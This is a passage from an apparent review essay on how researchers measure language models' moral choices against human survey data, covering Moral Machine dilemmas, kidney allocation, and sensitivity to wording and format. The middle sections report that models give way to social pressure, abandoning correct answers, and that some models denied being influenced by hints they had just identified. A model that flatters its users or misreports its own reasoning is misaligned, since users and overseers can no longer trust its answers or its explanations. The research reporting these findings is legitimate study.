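That line crosses the score of a random chooser somewhere between 5 and 11 billion parameters. Smaller models are typically further from people than a random chooser is, which requires strong preferences that people either lack or hold in the opposite direction. For example, bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that the two smaller versions of Google's Gemma 2 favored sparing the smaller group, with an AMCE of −0.4. Confusion is a more likely explanation than a moral view that fewer people should live, because such a view would be strange.

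Takemoto's first study provides direct evidence of such confusion. When asked why it had sacrificed the larger group, PaLM 2 often replied that doing so would result in fewer deaths.

The distance therefore partly measures how well a model reads the dilemmas. The results for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, fit this explanation, because reasoning helps most in smaller models, which are the most likely to misread a dilemma. By the fitted coefficients, reasoning brings a model with one billion parameters about 30 percent closer to people and one with 100 billion about 9 percent closer. The advantage disappears at around 550 billion.

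Size accounts for only half of the variation in distance (on a logarithmic scale), with large exceptions. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had a distance of 0.8 in the earlier study, and its successor of the same size had 1.6. The smallest Gemma model's distance rose from 1.1 to 2.0 over two updates. In the 2026 study, release date made no difference once Takemoto had allowed for size and reasoning, but 95 percent of the models came out within two years, so a trend would be hard to detect. The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are estimates by outsiders, because the companies do not publish them.

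### Who should get the kidney

The kidney task allows a fairer comparison because some of the people who answered it could decline to choose. Hadi Hosseini of Penn State and three colleagues gave it to nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They presented their paper, *Who Gets the Kidney?*, in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

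The first experiment used fourteen pairs of patients from the study by McElfresh and colleagues. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. When they differed only in age or drinking, the models nearly always sided with the human majority and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Most people also favored the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favor the one with fewer, and some other models were inconsistent.

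Answers also varied far more between people than between repeated runs of the same model. Across the fourteen pairs, 17 percent of human answers went against the majority. When the researchers asked each model the same questions 60 times, between 0.2 and 6 percent of its answers differed from its usual choice.

A second experiment tested which attribute the models put first when attributes conflicted. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. That makes eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs, which 289 people had judged in an earlier study. People generally put age before drinking, but many of the models did the opposite.

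Some models chose between patients based on a single attribute. Both DeepSeek models favored the younger patient regardless of drinking or health, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 favored the lighter drinker regardless of age or health. This kind of ordering is called lexicographic, because dictionaries sort words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties. People weighed the attributes against each other. They usually favored the younger patient, but might choose an older patient over a young one who drank heavily and had had cancer.

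The third experiment used pairs of patients from Boerstler and colleagues. The models agreed with people when one patient was better in every respect, but often went against the majority when each patient had some advantage. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work, and less to time on the waiting list. It is hard to conclude much from a mismatch with the majority on the difficult pairs, though, because people sometimes changed their own answers to them.

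### Models rarely flip the coin

Hosseini and colleagues then added "Flip a coin" to the options. In an earlier study by McElfresh and colleagues, people given that option chose it in about 30 percent of their decisions. The models hardly ever chose it, though Claude 3.5 Haiku did so more than the others. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference.

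When studies offered people a third option, it showed that many of those who had made a forced choice would rather not choose. Adding a third option barely changes the models' choices, but this is weak evidence that those choices rest on firm values, because developers train models to give the user an answer, and a model could pick a patient because of that training alone.

One objection to all these comparisons is that a single model is not a population, so nobody should expect it to vary like one. *Who Gets the Kidney?* answers that a hospital would consult the same system repeatedly, so its recommendations should be judged together. This is a good reason to care about the consequences, because if 17 percent of people would have chosen the other patient and the system never does, their view disappears from the decisions. But picking the other patient at random 17 percent of the time would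 not give their view serious consideration either. Reporting the disagreement would do more for them, and the researchers recommend that systems show several plausible recommendations and how often each comes up.

### What narrowed the gap

Showing the models examples did not help. The researchers gave each model 20 decisions by one person and asked it to predict the next 20. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61 to 57 percent, and most other models changed by only a few points. A simple decision tree fitted to the same 20 examples reached 77 percent, so the examples contained usable information.

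Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new data, worked better. The researchers trained four smaller open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on the next ten. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58 to 77 percent when it had to pick a patient and from 45 to 66 percent when it could also flip a coin. These results only matched those of much simpler statistical models trained on the same data.

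Before this training, the four models never flipped the coin. Afterwards they flipped it often, but in more than 60 percent of those cases the person had made a choice. They also missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors were unavoidable, since the models were not told whose answer they were predicting and people differ in how readily they flip.

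### What a small distance rewards

Calling a model aligned because it matches the Moral Machine results makes the website's forced answers the standard for alignment. Those answers include a preference for sparing high-status people (an AMCE of 0.35), although the most common answer on the status slider was to treat people equally. A model that ignored status would match that slider answer, but it would score as 0.35 away from people on that factor.

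The penalty grows if the model is impartial about more than status. Suppose it ignores age, sex, fitness and status, and matches visitors perfectly on the other five factors. This is roughly the policy that majorities supported in Bigman and Gray's second study, and it respects the German ethics commission's rule against distinguishing between victims by personal features. Its distance from the human figures would be:

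√(0.49² + 0.12² + 0.20² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.65

The closest of the 52 models, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, had a distance of 0.6. It would rank above the impartial model, even though it favors females much more strongly than people do.

Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a tiny network solely to match millions of Moral Machine decisions. It predicted 77 percent of the choices in scenarios it had not seen. With group size held constant, including a pregnant woman made the network about 12 percentage points more likely to spare a group. A criminal made it 10 points less likely, an elderly woman 6, a cat 5 and a homeless person 4. Goel and colleagues conclude that moral competence does not require a large model. Their network is competent at predicting respondents' choices, and it has learned to rate a group lower for including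 someone old or homeless.

Researchers who use the measure know about this problem. In 2023, Takemoto cited Bigman and Gray and warned that binary scenarios may overestimate some preferences. Jin and colleagues say the human data describe how people respond, not how a system should act. In the 2026 study, Takemoto says alignment means agreement with the website's aggregate preferences, not with a universal moral standard.

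Takemoto argues for using the Moral Machine because its dilemmas have no objectively correct answer. Many tests of moral reasoning grade a model against one, whereas the Moral Machine records how strongly each consideration influences people. Takemoto adds that developers are less likely to have trained their models to do well on it. The lack of an answer key is a real advantage, but nine averages preserve less of the disagreement than Takemoto suggests. The 2026 study also goes beyond description when it recommends larger models for safety-critical uses on the grounds that their moral judgment is more reliable.

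Researchers can also use the human data to test only whether a model captures how countries differ. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) rescales each preference so that the country where it is weakest scores 0 and the country where it is strongest scores 1. If the two-option format inflated a preference equally everywhere, the rescaling would remove the inflation. But the rescaled scores no longer show what people chose. Japan scores 0 for sparing the larger group, although its AMCE of 0.374 means Japanese visitors clearly favored doing so.

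A model might also match people's choices because its training data included accounts of the experiment. Takemoto replies that the scenarios are random combinations of many features, so a model is unlikely to have been trained on them, and that models from different companies follow the same trend. This rules out memorized scenarios, but the training data could still include some of the many articles about the Moral Machine that report that people prefer to spare the young. Larger models generally memorize more of their training data, so the scaling result would look much the same if they were reproducing the published findings.

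The models' errors suggest that they were not mainly recalling published results. The preference for the young is among the experiment's most famous results, yet GPT-4o showed it weakly and later versions of GPT-3.5 hardly at all, while both greatly exaggerated the little-known preference for pedestrians. A cleaner test would be to survey people about a factor that the Moral Machine never included, and question the models before publishing people's answers.

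## Whether language models' answers survive a change in the question

A language model that answers "Case 1" might be responding to the label, the position or the wording rather than to the people in that case. Every comparison between models and Moral Machine visitors assumes that it is responding to the people. Researchers can test this assumption more thoroughly with models than with people, because they can give a model the same dilemma in dozens of forms, with no memory of earlier versions to affect its answers.

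### Option order and labels

Suppose a model picks the first option 70 percent of the time, whatever it says. A researcher who always lists the children first will find that the model saves children 70 percent of the time. If the researcher then lists them second, the figure falls to 30 percent, and the average of the two is 50. The table compares this model with two others:

| Percentage choosing to save the children | Children first | Children second | Average |
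|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to position | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Responds only to content | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Responds to both | 90 | 50 | 70 |

The first two models give the same answer until the order of the options changes. Averaging over both orders recovers each model's preference, but an average of 50 is ambiguous. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that an indifferent model with no bias toward the first option should give each label half of the probability. A model that ignores the content and always picks the first option will also average 50.

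Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's first experiment with Llama 2 and found that the program generating the scenarios had not balanced the two cases. In dilemmas about age, choosing Case 1 spared the older group about 75 percent of the time. A model that ignored age and always answered "Case 1" would therefore have an AMCE of about −0.5 for age, which looks like a strong preference for the elderly. If it always answered "Case 2", it would score about +0.5, almost exactly the human figure of 0.49.

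Llama 2 did lean toward the label "Case 1". When Oh and Demberg renamed the cases "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all its valid answers were "(B)", and almost all of its apparent moral preferences reversed. Any later study that reused the unbalanced program would have the same distortion, which matters most for models that strongly favor one label.

Oh and Demberg then balanced the scenarios and gave them to four open models in 16 formats that varied the labels, order, punctuation and phrasing. The largest model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for 12.6 percent of dilemmas. The other three each did so for 1.3 percent or less.

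But requiring the same answer in all 16 formats is a severe test. A model that randomly departed from its usual answer in 12 percent of formats would also pass only about 13 percent of the time. Some formats changed the question slightly, for example by asking which case was better "for you" instead of for autonomous driving.

Oh and Demberg compared each model's answers across three formats at a time, using dilemmas that differed in one main factor. Random answers would include a disagreement in 75 percent of these sets. Llama 3.1's answers disagreed in 70 percent of sets when the groups differed in sex and 59 percent when they differed in age, but in only 22 percent when they differed in number and 16 percent when the choice was between people and pets. So its preferences for humans and for larger groups were fairly robust, while its answers about sex were close to random. People's answers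 also varied by factor in Bigman and Gray's surveys, where nearly everyone wanted the car to ignore sex but most still wanted it to save more lives.

### Approving and opposing

Someone who disapproves of pushing a man off a footbridge should answer "no" to "Do you approve?" and "yes" to "Do you oppose it?" In a 2025 PNAS paper, Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported that language models often give the same answer to both questions, far more often than people do. They also found that models had a stronger omission bias than people.

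A pair of contradictory answers does not show what caused the contradiction. The model may be responding to the word "yes" itself, to its usual position as the first option, or to its meaning as agreement with what the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these three influences by varying them independently in 1.35 million trials. The study covered 20 moral dilemmas and ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, most of them at several reasoning settings.

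Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest yes-no effect. When "yes" was printed first, its probability of supporting a course of action was 91 percentage points lower if support required answering "yes" than if it required answering "no", so it nearly always answered "no". When "no" was printed first, the gap was 49 points. The average of the two gaps, 70 points, is the bias toward the word "no", and half the difference between them, 21 points, is the bias toward whichever answer comes last.

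Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant what. GPT-5.6-Luna had passed the ordinary yes-no test without reasoning, with a gap of only 8 points. With neutral labels, it was 42 points more likely to support an action when doing so meant affirming the question. Affirming the question in the ordinary test required the word "yes", so a bias toward the word "no" had probably hidden this tendency.

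Reasoning reduced these effects, but unevenly. It removed most of Sonnet 4.5's yes-no effect and cut Luna's preference for affirming to 22 points. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it nearly eliminated the effect of position but left the effect of the word in place. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one detectable effect. With so many comparisons and only 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, chance may explain some of the small effects, but it does not explain the large ones.

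### Why close decisions change most

Huang's models mostly gave contradictory answers on dilemmas they found close. To describe this, Huang used ratings on numerical scales to estimate how strongly each model favored one course over the other. If *θ* is that leaning, the probability of choosing the course under two opposite wordings is:

*p* = σ((*θ* ± *m*)/*s*)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The wording shifts the leaning up or down by *m*, and *s* sets how gradually the probability changes as the leaning grows. If *m* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.3, a model with no leaning would choose the course 66 percent of the time under one wording and 34 percent under the other. A model with a strong leaning of 0.8 would choose it 97 and 88 percent of the time.

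A test of easy dilemmas can therefore make a susceptible model look stable. Wording had little overall effect on Gemini 3 Flash, but only three dilemmas were close for it, and in Huang's fitted model the result comes from two opposing biases. For GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close and the answer word still had almost no effect, which is much better evidence of robustness.

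People's answers also change most on close decisions, as they did in the repeated kidney choices. But those changes appeared when people answered the same question on different days, whereas a model can reliably give one answer in one format and the opposite answer in another.

### Rewordings that should change the answer

Stable answers are desirable only when the meaning of the question stays the same. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small wording changes to 30 moral scenarios that considerably changed their meaning. For example, cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the edited scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and gave both sets to four models.

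| Scenario | People: original → edited | GPT-4o-mini: original → edited |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts off an elder's beard to shame / shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Campaigns to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Sets traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

On the original scenarios, the models' ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's, at 0.97 or higher. When the scenarios were changed, people's average ratings moved by 2.2 points, but GPT-4o-mini's moved by only 0.4. Ratings from Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25.

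This study found that the models' answers changed too little when the scenarios were edited. *Who Gets the Kidney?* cites it for nearly the reverse, as evidence that minor changes to a prompt can substantially alter models' answers. Schröder and colleagues argue that the models were responding to the similarity of the text and not to its meaning. That fits these results, but all four models are old, and GPT-4o-mini was small for its time. People also disagreed a lot about the edited scenarios, some of which are bizarre, and the human averages don't show this.

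The study does undermine one kind of evidence for alignment, a high correlation with people's answers on published scenarios. A model can have that correlation and still answer incorrectly when a single word makes an act wrong. Checking for this requires new scenarios in which the right answer changes, as well as rewordings in which it should stay the same.

### Hints and social pressure

Users often hint at the answer they want when they ask a question. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of hints in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. They asked models from five families which of two groups to save from death, first without a hint, then with each of two matched hints, one favoring each group. The groups differed in sex, age, wealth, nationality or handedness. Most hints were a single sentence, such as a claim that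 people in a recent survey preferred saving one group.

A hint changed by an average of 15 percentage points how often models chose a group, while repeating the original question changed it by about 1 point. In 44 percent of the conditions where a model had shown no detectable preference between two groups on the plain question, hints pushed it more easily toward one group than toward the other.

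About 18 percent of the statistically significant shifts went in the opposite direction from the one the hint intended, as did 75 percent of those for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. The researchers then asked models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them. In 78 percent of the trials sampled from conditions where hints had backfired, the model correctly identified the hint but denied that it had affected the choice. A model's account of its reasons is therefore a poor check on its answers.

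Not all of these shifts are format artifacts, because a hint can carry information. An assistant should give some weight to what its user wants, but no one has a reason to want the answer to change when the options are labeled "(A)" instead of "Case 1". The results are more worrying for anyone who treats a model's answer to the plain question as its fixed position. Reasoning didn't solve this, because it weakened the effect of social pressure but strengthened the effect of examples in which someone had already chosen a particular group.

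In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favored an answer, which either matched or contradicted the benchmark's answer key. On factual questions, the models corrected 40 percent of their wrong answers when pushed toward the right one and abandoned 32 percent of their right answers when pushed toward a wrong one. On moral questions, both figures were 37 percent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

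The data don't support a conclusion that strong. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the moral answer key only 50.3 percent of the time, about what guessing would produce on two-option questions. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the key, the key splits them into "right" and "wrong" at random. Pressure against the first answer then counts as misleading for the "right" group and helpful for the "wrong" group, so the two rates will be about equal however the model weighs moral advice. GPT-4o agreed with the key 48.6 percent of the time, which suggests that the questions or the key didn't work as intended.

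The study shows that many models readily change their moral answers under pressure, even when the pressure contains no argument. The share of answers that changed ranged from about one in nine for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters to nearly two in three for GPT-4o-mini. Both kinds of pressure changed more answers when models were asked to reason step by step, and fewer when they were told to judge independently.

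### Open answers and additional options

Röttger and colleagues made an early case for open answers in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They gave models a well-known political questionnaire and found that the answers changed when models could respond freely instead of choosing from the options. Oh and Demberg point out that users don't normally ask models for opinions through multiple-choice questionnaires.

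Some researchers still require the model to choose. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, researchers gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet ethical dilemmas written for people. When a model declined on the grounds that it had no moral preferences, they asked it again to pick one of the options. This makes the data complete, but the final answers don't show which questions the model first declined to answer.

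Huang tested free text with more recent models. Each model read a dilemma and two possible courses of action, then wrote in its own words what it would do. Two other models classified the answers, about 23,000 in all. They agreed that 97.5 percent committed to one course, and in those cases they always agreed on which one. The free-text decisions also correlated strongly with the models' numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87).

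So models can express much the same judgment in ratings and in free text, even when their yes-or-no answers contradict each other. Researchers can therefore measure these judgments without answer codes by having a second model classify the responses. But the models were still given two courses of action, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have proposed on their own.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, tested what happens when a dilemma has more than two options. They added two options to each of 307 two-option dilemmas, about half from film plots and half about decisions an AI might face. One new option was a compromise, and the other changed the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in somebody the original options left out. People or GPT-5 wrote the new options.

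| Percentage choosing either new option | Written by people | Written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 62 |
| 15 language models | 41 | 82 |

Most people chose an option that the original dilemma had left out, so the two-option version had poorly reflected what they wanted done. The models also often chose a new option, and did so twice as often when GPT-5 had written the alternatives. Other companies' models showed this pattern as well as GPT-5, so self-recognition is unlikely to explain it. The models may prefer the same writing style, or GPT-5's proposals may have been better. The two sets of alternatives also belonged to different dilemmas, so Choi and colleagues treat the difference as descriptive.

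In both groups, the new compromise options were unpopular for some categories of dilemma, such as the film-based dilemmas about safety and security. Researchers therefore can't assume that most answers will always shift to an added option.

### Cultural alignment scores

Many studies measure a model's cultural alignment, meaning how closely its answers match those of people in a particular country. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether these scores depend on the test's design. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and varied two things that shouldn't matter: the order of the answer scale, and whether the model was asked for an answer's number or its full text.

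These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's answers could therefore appear to shift from one culture to another because the list began with "Not at all important" instead of "Very important".

A second test used 600 pairs of job application letters written to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Some of the largest shifts came from asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating the letters, and from casting it as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Khan and colleagues call the change of role trivial, but that is debatable. An applicant and an employer can reasonably want different things from a letter, so the reversed answer scale is cleaner evidence.

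The researchers also told models to answer as people from a given country would. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers differed from human answers by about six times as much, on average, as different countries' answers differed from one another. An optimized prompt reduced this to about twice as much. Another country's survey results would have predicted opinion in Nigeria better than one of these models told to answer as a Nigerian.

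In the paper, grouping countries by only one or two cultural dimensions gave nearly random results for the human survey data as well as for the models, so a short questionnaire is a weak basis for calling anyone's values Western or Eastern.

### Choices that fit a single ranking

The strongest evidence that models have stable preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 percent. They typically asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

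They then looked for a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher ones. Because models sometimes contradict themselves, the researchers gave each outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*². The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then:

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility one unit higher than *y* and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 percent of the time. The researchers fit the averages and variances to the observed choices, ask the model about more pairs whose utilities are close, and repeat the process. They then test whether the fitted values predict choices left out of the fit.

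These predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. For the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were much the same across seven languages, different labels, typing errors and rephrased questions.

Such stability is compatible with the results of Oh and Demberg because the two studies measured different things. A ranking that runs from an asteroid impact to a gift of $500,000 can stay almost the same even if many close decisions flip. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders of the options, which cancels the effect of position.

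They argue that position effects are a way of expressing indifference. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently took $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Treating such answers as ties also made the utilities better at predicting other choices. This explanation of the example is convincing, and it agrees with Huang's finding that format matters most when a decision is close. It also means that the forced choice recorded a tie as a preference, which researchers could detect only by asking again in the other order.

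### What coherence does not establish

Coherence rules out random answers, but many processes can produce it. A program that always chose the outcome that came first in the alphabet would have no cycles in its preferences, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. The models' rankings survived translation, so a rule that superficial does not explain their choices. But a model that predicted what most people would prefer, without preferring any outcome itself, could pass the same tests.

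Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence beyond coherence. They could predict the utilities from larger models' internal activity. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility answer more than 60 percent of the time. This connects the forced choices to free answers, although naming a painting is still a stated preference.

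Their most widely noticed result was that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated this by fitting a curve for each country, *U* = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives, and finding the numbers of American and Japanese lives that gave equal utility. The ratio depends heavily on *a*, which describes how much the number of lives affects the model's choices.

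Suppose *a* is 0.2 for both countries and *b* is 0.46 higher for Japan. The exchange rate is then ten American lives to one Japanese life, because 0.2 × ln(10) is 0.46. But with variances of 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 63 percent of the time. If *a* were 1, the same difference in *b* would give a rate of 1.6 to one. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a modest preference for one nationality in a model that gives little weight to the number of lives.

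Khan and colleagues tested the effect of forcing a choice by asking GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two rating scales. The model favored some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included one.

Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated something like this, writing that a model might deny valuing some nationalities more if asked directly, while its choices revealed that it did. The Moral Machine's creators offered a similar explanation for visitors who favored high-status people in dilemmas but chose equality on the slider. Both results can be real, because GPT-4o may have a tendency that appears when it has to choose and also a policy of treating nationalities equally that it follows when it can. The exchange rate describes only the tendency, which a system that can decline to rank nationalities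 may never act on.

GPT-4o doesn't choose the neutral answer on every subject, however, since it was one of the models that hardly ever flipped the coin when allocating a kidney. Developers have obvious reasons to train a model not to rank nationalities, while a request to allocate an organ seems to require a decision. Neither experiment alone shows how likely the model is to remain neutral across subjects.

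Later work has questioned both whether models have a single ranking and whether it influences their behavior. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several rankings together predict models' choices better than one does, in experiments that varied the order, wording and labels. A model might use different standards for different comparisons, and this variation would appear as noise under a single utility function.

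*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities that predicted more than 85 percent of models' unseen choices. The models then did tasks in a competition and were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. Outcomes that the models ranked highly did not work as incentives. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman also found no reliable improvement when they tried to motivate models with the models' own preferences. These results weaken the idea that the utilities act as goals, though a model trained to do its best on every task may have no extra effort to give.

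### Artifacts that models share with people

People and models both change their answers when a neutral or intermediate option is offered, and both are least consistent when the decision is close. Models also show human biases more strongly than people do, as Cheung and colleagues found for omission bias and for the difference in answers between "approve" and "oppose" wordings.

Other faults seem to occur mainly in models. Tjuatja and colleagues, whose work Oh and Demberg summarize, found that typing errors and scrambled letters change models' survey answers, although such errors are known to have little effect on people's. Moral Machine visitors chose much the same way whether an outcome appeared on the left or the right, while some models chose almost entirely by the option's label. Schröder and colleagues found the opposite problem in the models they tested, which did not respond to changes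 in meaning that people noticed.

The same artifact can also distort a model's results more than a crowd's. Some people in a crowd may favor the first option and others the last, so their tendencies partly cancel out. Repeated answers from one model share the same tendency, so asking it 50,000 times in one format only measures that tendency more precisely.

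## What choice data can and cannot tell the designers of an aligned AI

Forced-choice answers can be useful to a designer even if they exaggerate how many people hold a view. How much the exaggeration matters depends on what the designer does with the answers. The table lists five uses, starting with the one that requires the least from the data.

| Use | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Predicting what the public will resent | Reactions to decisions a machine has already made, including decisions reached by impartial rules |
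| Exposing biases to screen out | A leaning that appears in people's choices, and a reason to think it wrong |
| Informing deliberation | Considered answers from a representative sample that hold up when the wording and format change |
| Aggregating choices into a decision rule | People's first choice among all feasible rules, how strongly they hold it, and a fair way to combine their views |
| Serving as the target of alignment | All of the above, plus an argument that an AI ought to satisfy preferences |

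### Predicting what the public will resent

Awad and colleagues compare their results with the rules that Germany's ethics commission proposed in 2017, which they describe as the only official guidelines so far for the ethical choices of self-driving cars. The results match the rule that puts human life above animal life. The commission took no clear position on whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, and Awad and colleagues think it useful to know that the public would strongly support doing so.

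The German commission's ban on distinctions by age conflicts with the preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues warn that policymakers who give children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a "strong backlash" when a self-driving car sacrifices children. They do not conclude that Germany should drop the ban.

That is plausible, but visitors to the website only said whom they would spare. To predict a backlash, researchers would need to compare people's anger at a car that killed a child because it stayed in its lane with their anger at one that steered into a 70-year-old because of his age. In De Freitas and Cikara's experiments, deliberately targeting members of certain groups caused more outrage than choosing at random. If the same is true of age, steering into the older man could cause the worse backlash, even among people who had clicked to spare the child.

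Approval is also a poor guide to what people will buy. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) describes earlier research by the Moral Machine's creators in which 76 percent of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. But on a scale from 1 to 100, participants rated their willingness to buy a car that protects its passengers at 50, and a car that would sacrifice them at 19.

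### Exposing biases

Forced choice may reveal leanings that respondents would not endorse as a rule, because they cannot answer "treat them equally." Moral Machine visitors apparently showed such a leaning when they favored people of high status. Savulescu and colleagues cite smaller trolley studies in which many people put compatriots before foreigners, and some discriminated by race, class or disability. In a study called the Intensive Care Lifeboat, participants choosing which of two infants to save always put the non-disabled infant first, even when the disability was mild. Anyone planning to train a machine on human choices should want to find such leanings beforehand.

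Before calling a leaning a bias, however, researchers have to rule out that respondents were merely breaking a tie by the only difference they could see. They also need a reason to call the leaning wrong. It is a good reason if respondents themselves reject the leaning, which makes social status a fairly clear case of bias, but a leaning can also be a prejudice that respondents sincerely endorse.

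Savulescu and colleagues say that whether a preference for saving non-disabled people is a prejudice depends partly on how disability affects well-being. They cite evidence that disabled people often report high satisfaction with their lives, and that most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if they were disabled. Asking people to judge more dilemmas would not have provided this evidence.

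### Filtering preferences through ethical theory

Some critics oppose any use of the data to inform policy. Harris called the Moral Machine work "useless" and thought it outrageous that citizens' preferences might decide who is spared. *Programming Away Human Rights and Responsibilities?* (Kochupillai, Lütge and Poszler, 2020) accepts that the experiment collected a useful set of intuitions, but argues that building its findings into machines would violate human rights law and human dignity.

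Savulescu and colleagues agree that some preferences, such as one for saving your own ethnic group first, are too unjust to count, however popular they are. Almost everyone in some places once believed that women should be subordinate to men, but that did not make the belief right.

But they think Harris's alternative, relying on moral theory, has a similar weakness. Philosophers disagree about which theory is correct, and they test theories against their own intuitions, which are also vulnerable to framing effects. Ignoring the public could therefore replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". In a democracy, public support is also a reason to adopt a policy, though not a decisive one.

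Their proposal, collective reflective equilibrium in practice, adapts a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which a person adjusts moral principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. The collective version has three stages:

1. Researchers screen the survey data. They leave out answers that depend on mood, question order or irrelevant wording, and check that respondents understood the question, had time to think and represented the population. Where they can, they also compare stated preferences with behavior.
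2. Deliberators compare the remaining preferences with several serious ethical theories. A preference gains support from each theory that agrees with it, and they discard it if most or all reasonable theories reject it.
3. Policymakers and experts turn the result into a policy, drawing where possible on discussions in citizens' juries. The policy then goes through the normal democratic process.

Savulescu and colleagues try this on the Moral Machine results with three theories. In a Kantian view, people have equal dignity, so it is wrong to trade one person off against another. Under utilitarianism, the right choice is whichever produces the most well-being. Under contractualism, the right rule is the one people would choose if they didn't know which person in the accident they would be.

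| Should the car favor … | Kantian equality | Utilitarianism | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| the larger group? | No, on a strict reading | Yes | Yes |
| the young? | No | Yes | Probably, if the age gap is large |
| women? | No | No | No |

They would reject the preference for women, accept the preference for saving more people, and keep deliberating about age. Large age gaps might matter even if small ones do not. Participants in the Lifeboat study tended to toss a coin when choosing between an infant expected to live to 40 and one expected to live to 41, but only two of 109 did so when choosing between saving one life and saving five.

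The method is sensible, but Savulescu and colleagues screen the Moral Machine data too leniently. They report no difference between visitors who used the pictures and those who read the written descriptions, but Awad and colleagues found larger effects among visitors who had opened a description. They also don't address the lack of an option to treat people equally. If they had included Bigman and Gray's results, which cover that option, in the screening, the preference for saving women would have failed, the preference for saving more people would have passed, and the question of age would have remained open.

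The ethical theories gave the same three verdicts. Three cases are too few to show that the two tests generally agree, but they suggest that screening for format artifacts would remove some preferences before anyone had to argue about them.

A vote without reasons also gives deliberators little to work with. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu make this criticism of referendums in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, because the coarse results leave out the reasoning behind people's preferences. People may prefer to save the young, for example, because younger people usually have more years ahead of them. They may also accept the "fair innings" argument, which holds that health resources should go toward giving everyone a reasonable span of life, originally set at about 70 years. Savulescu (2025) credits this argument to Harris himself in *Collective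 Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*.

Counting future years and the fair innings argument both favor saving a girl over a man of 80. Between people of 20 and 40, counting future years favors the younger person, but on a simple reading of the fair innings argument their claims are equal, because neither has yet lived a full lifespan. A car's designer would have to know which argument people accept, and cannot tell from a click on the younger group.

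### Germany's rule against weighing personal features

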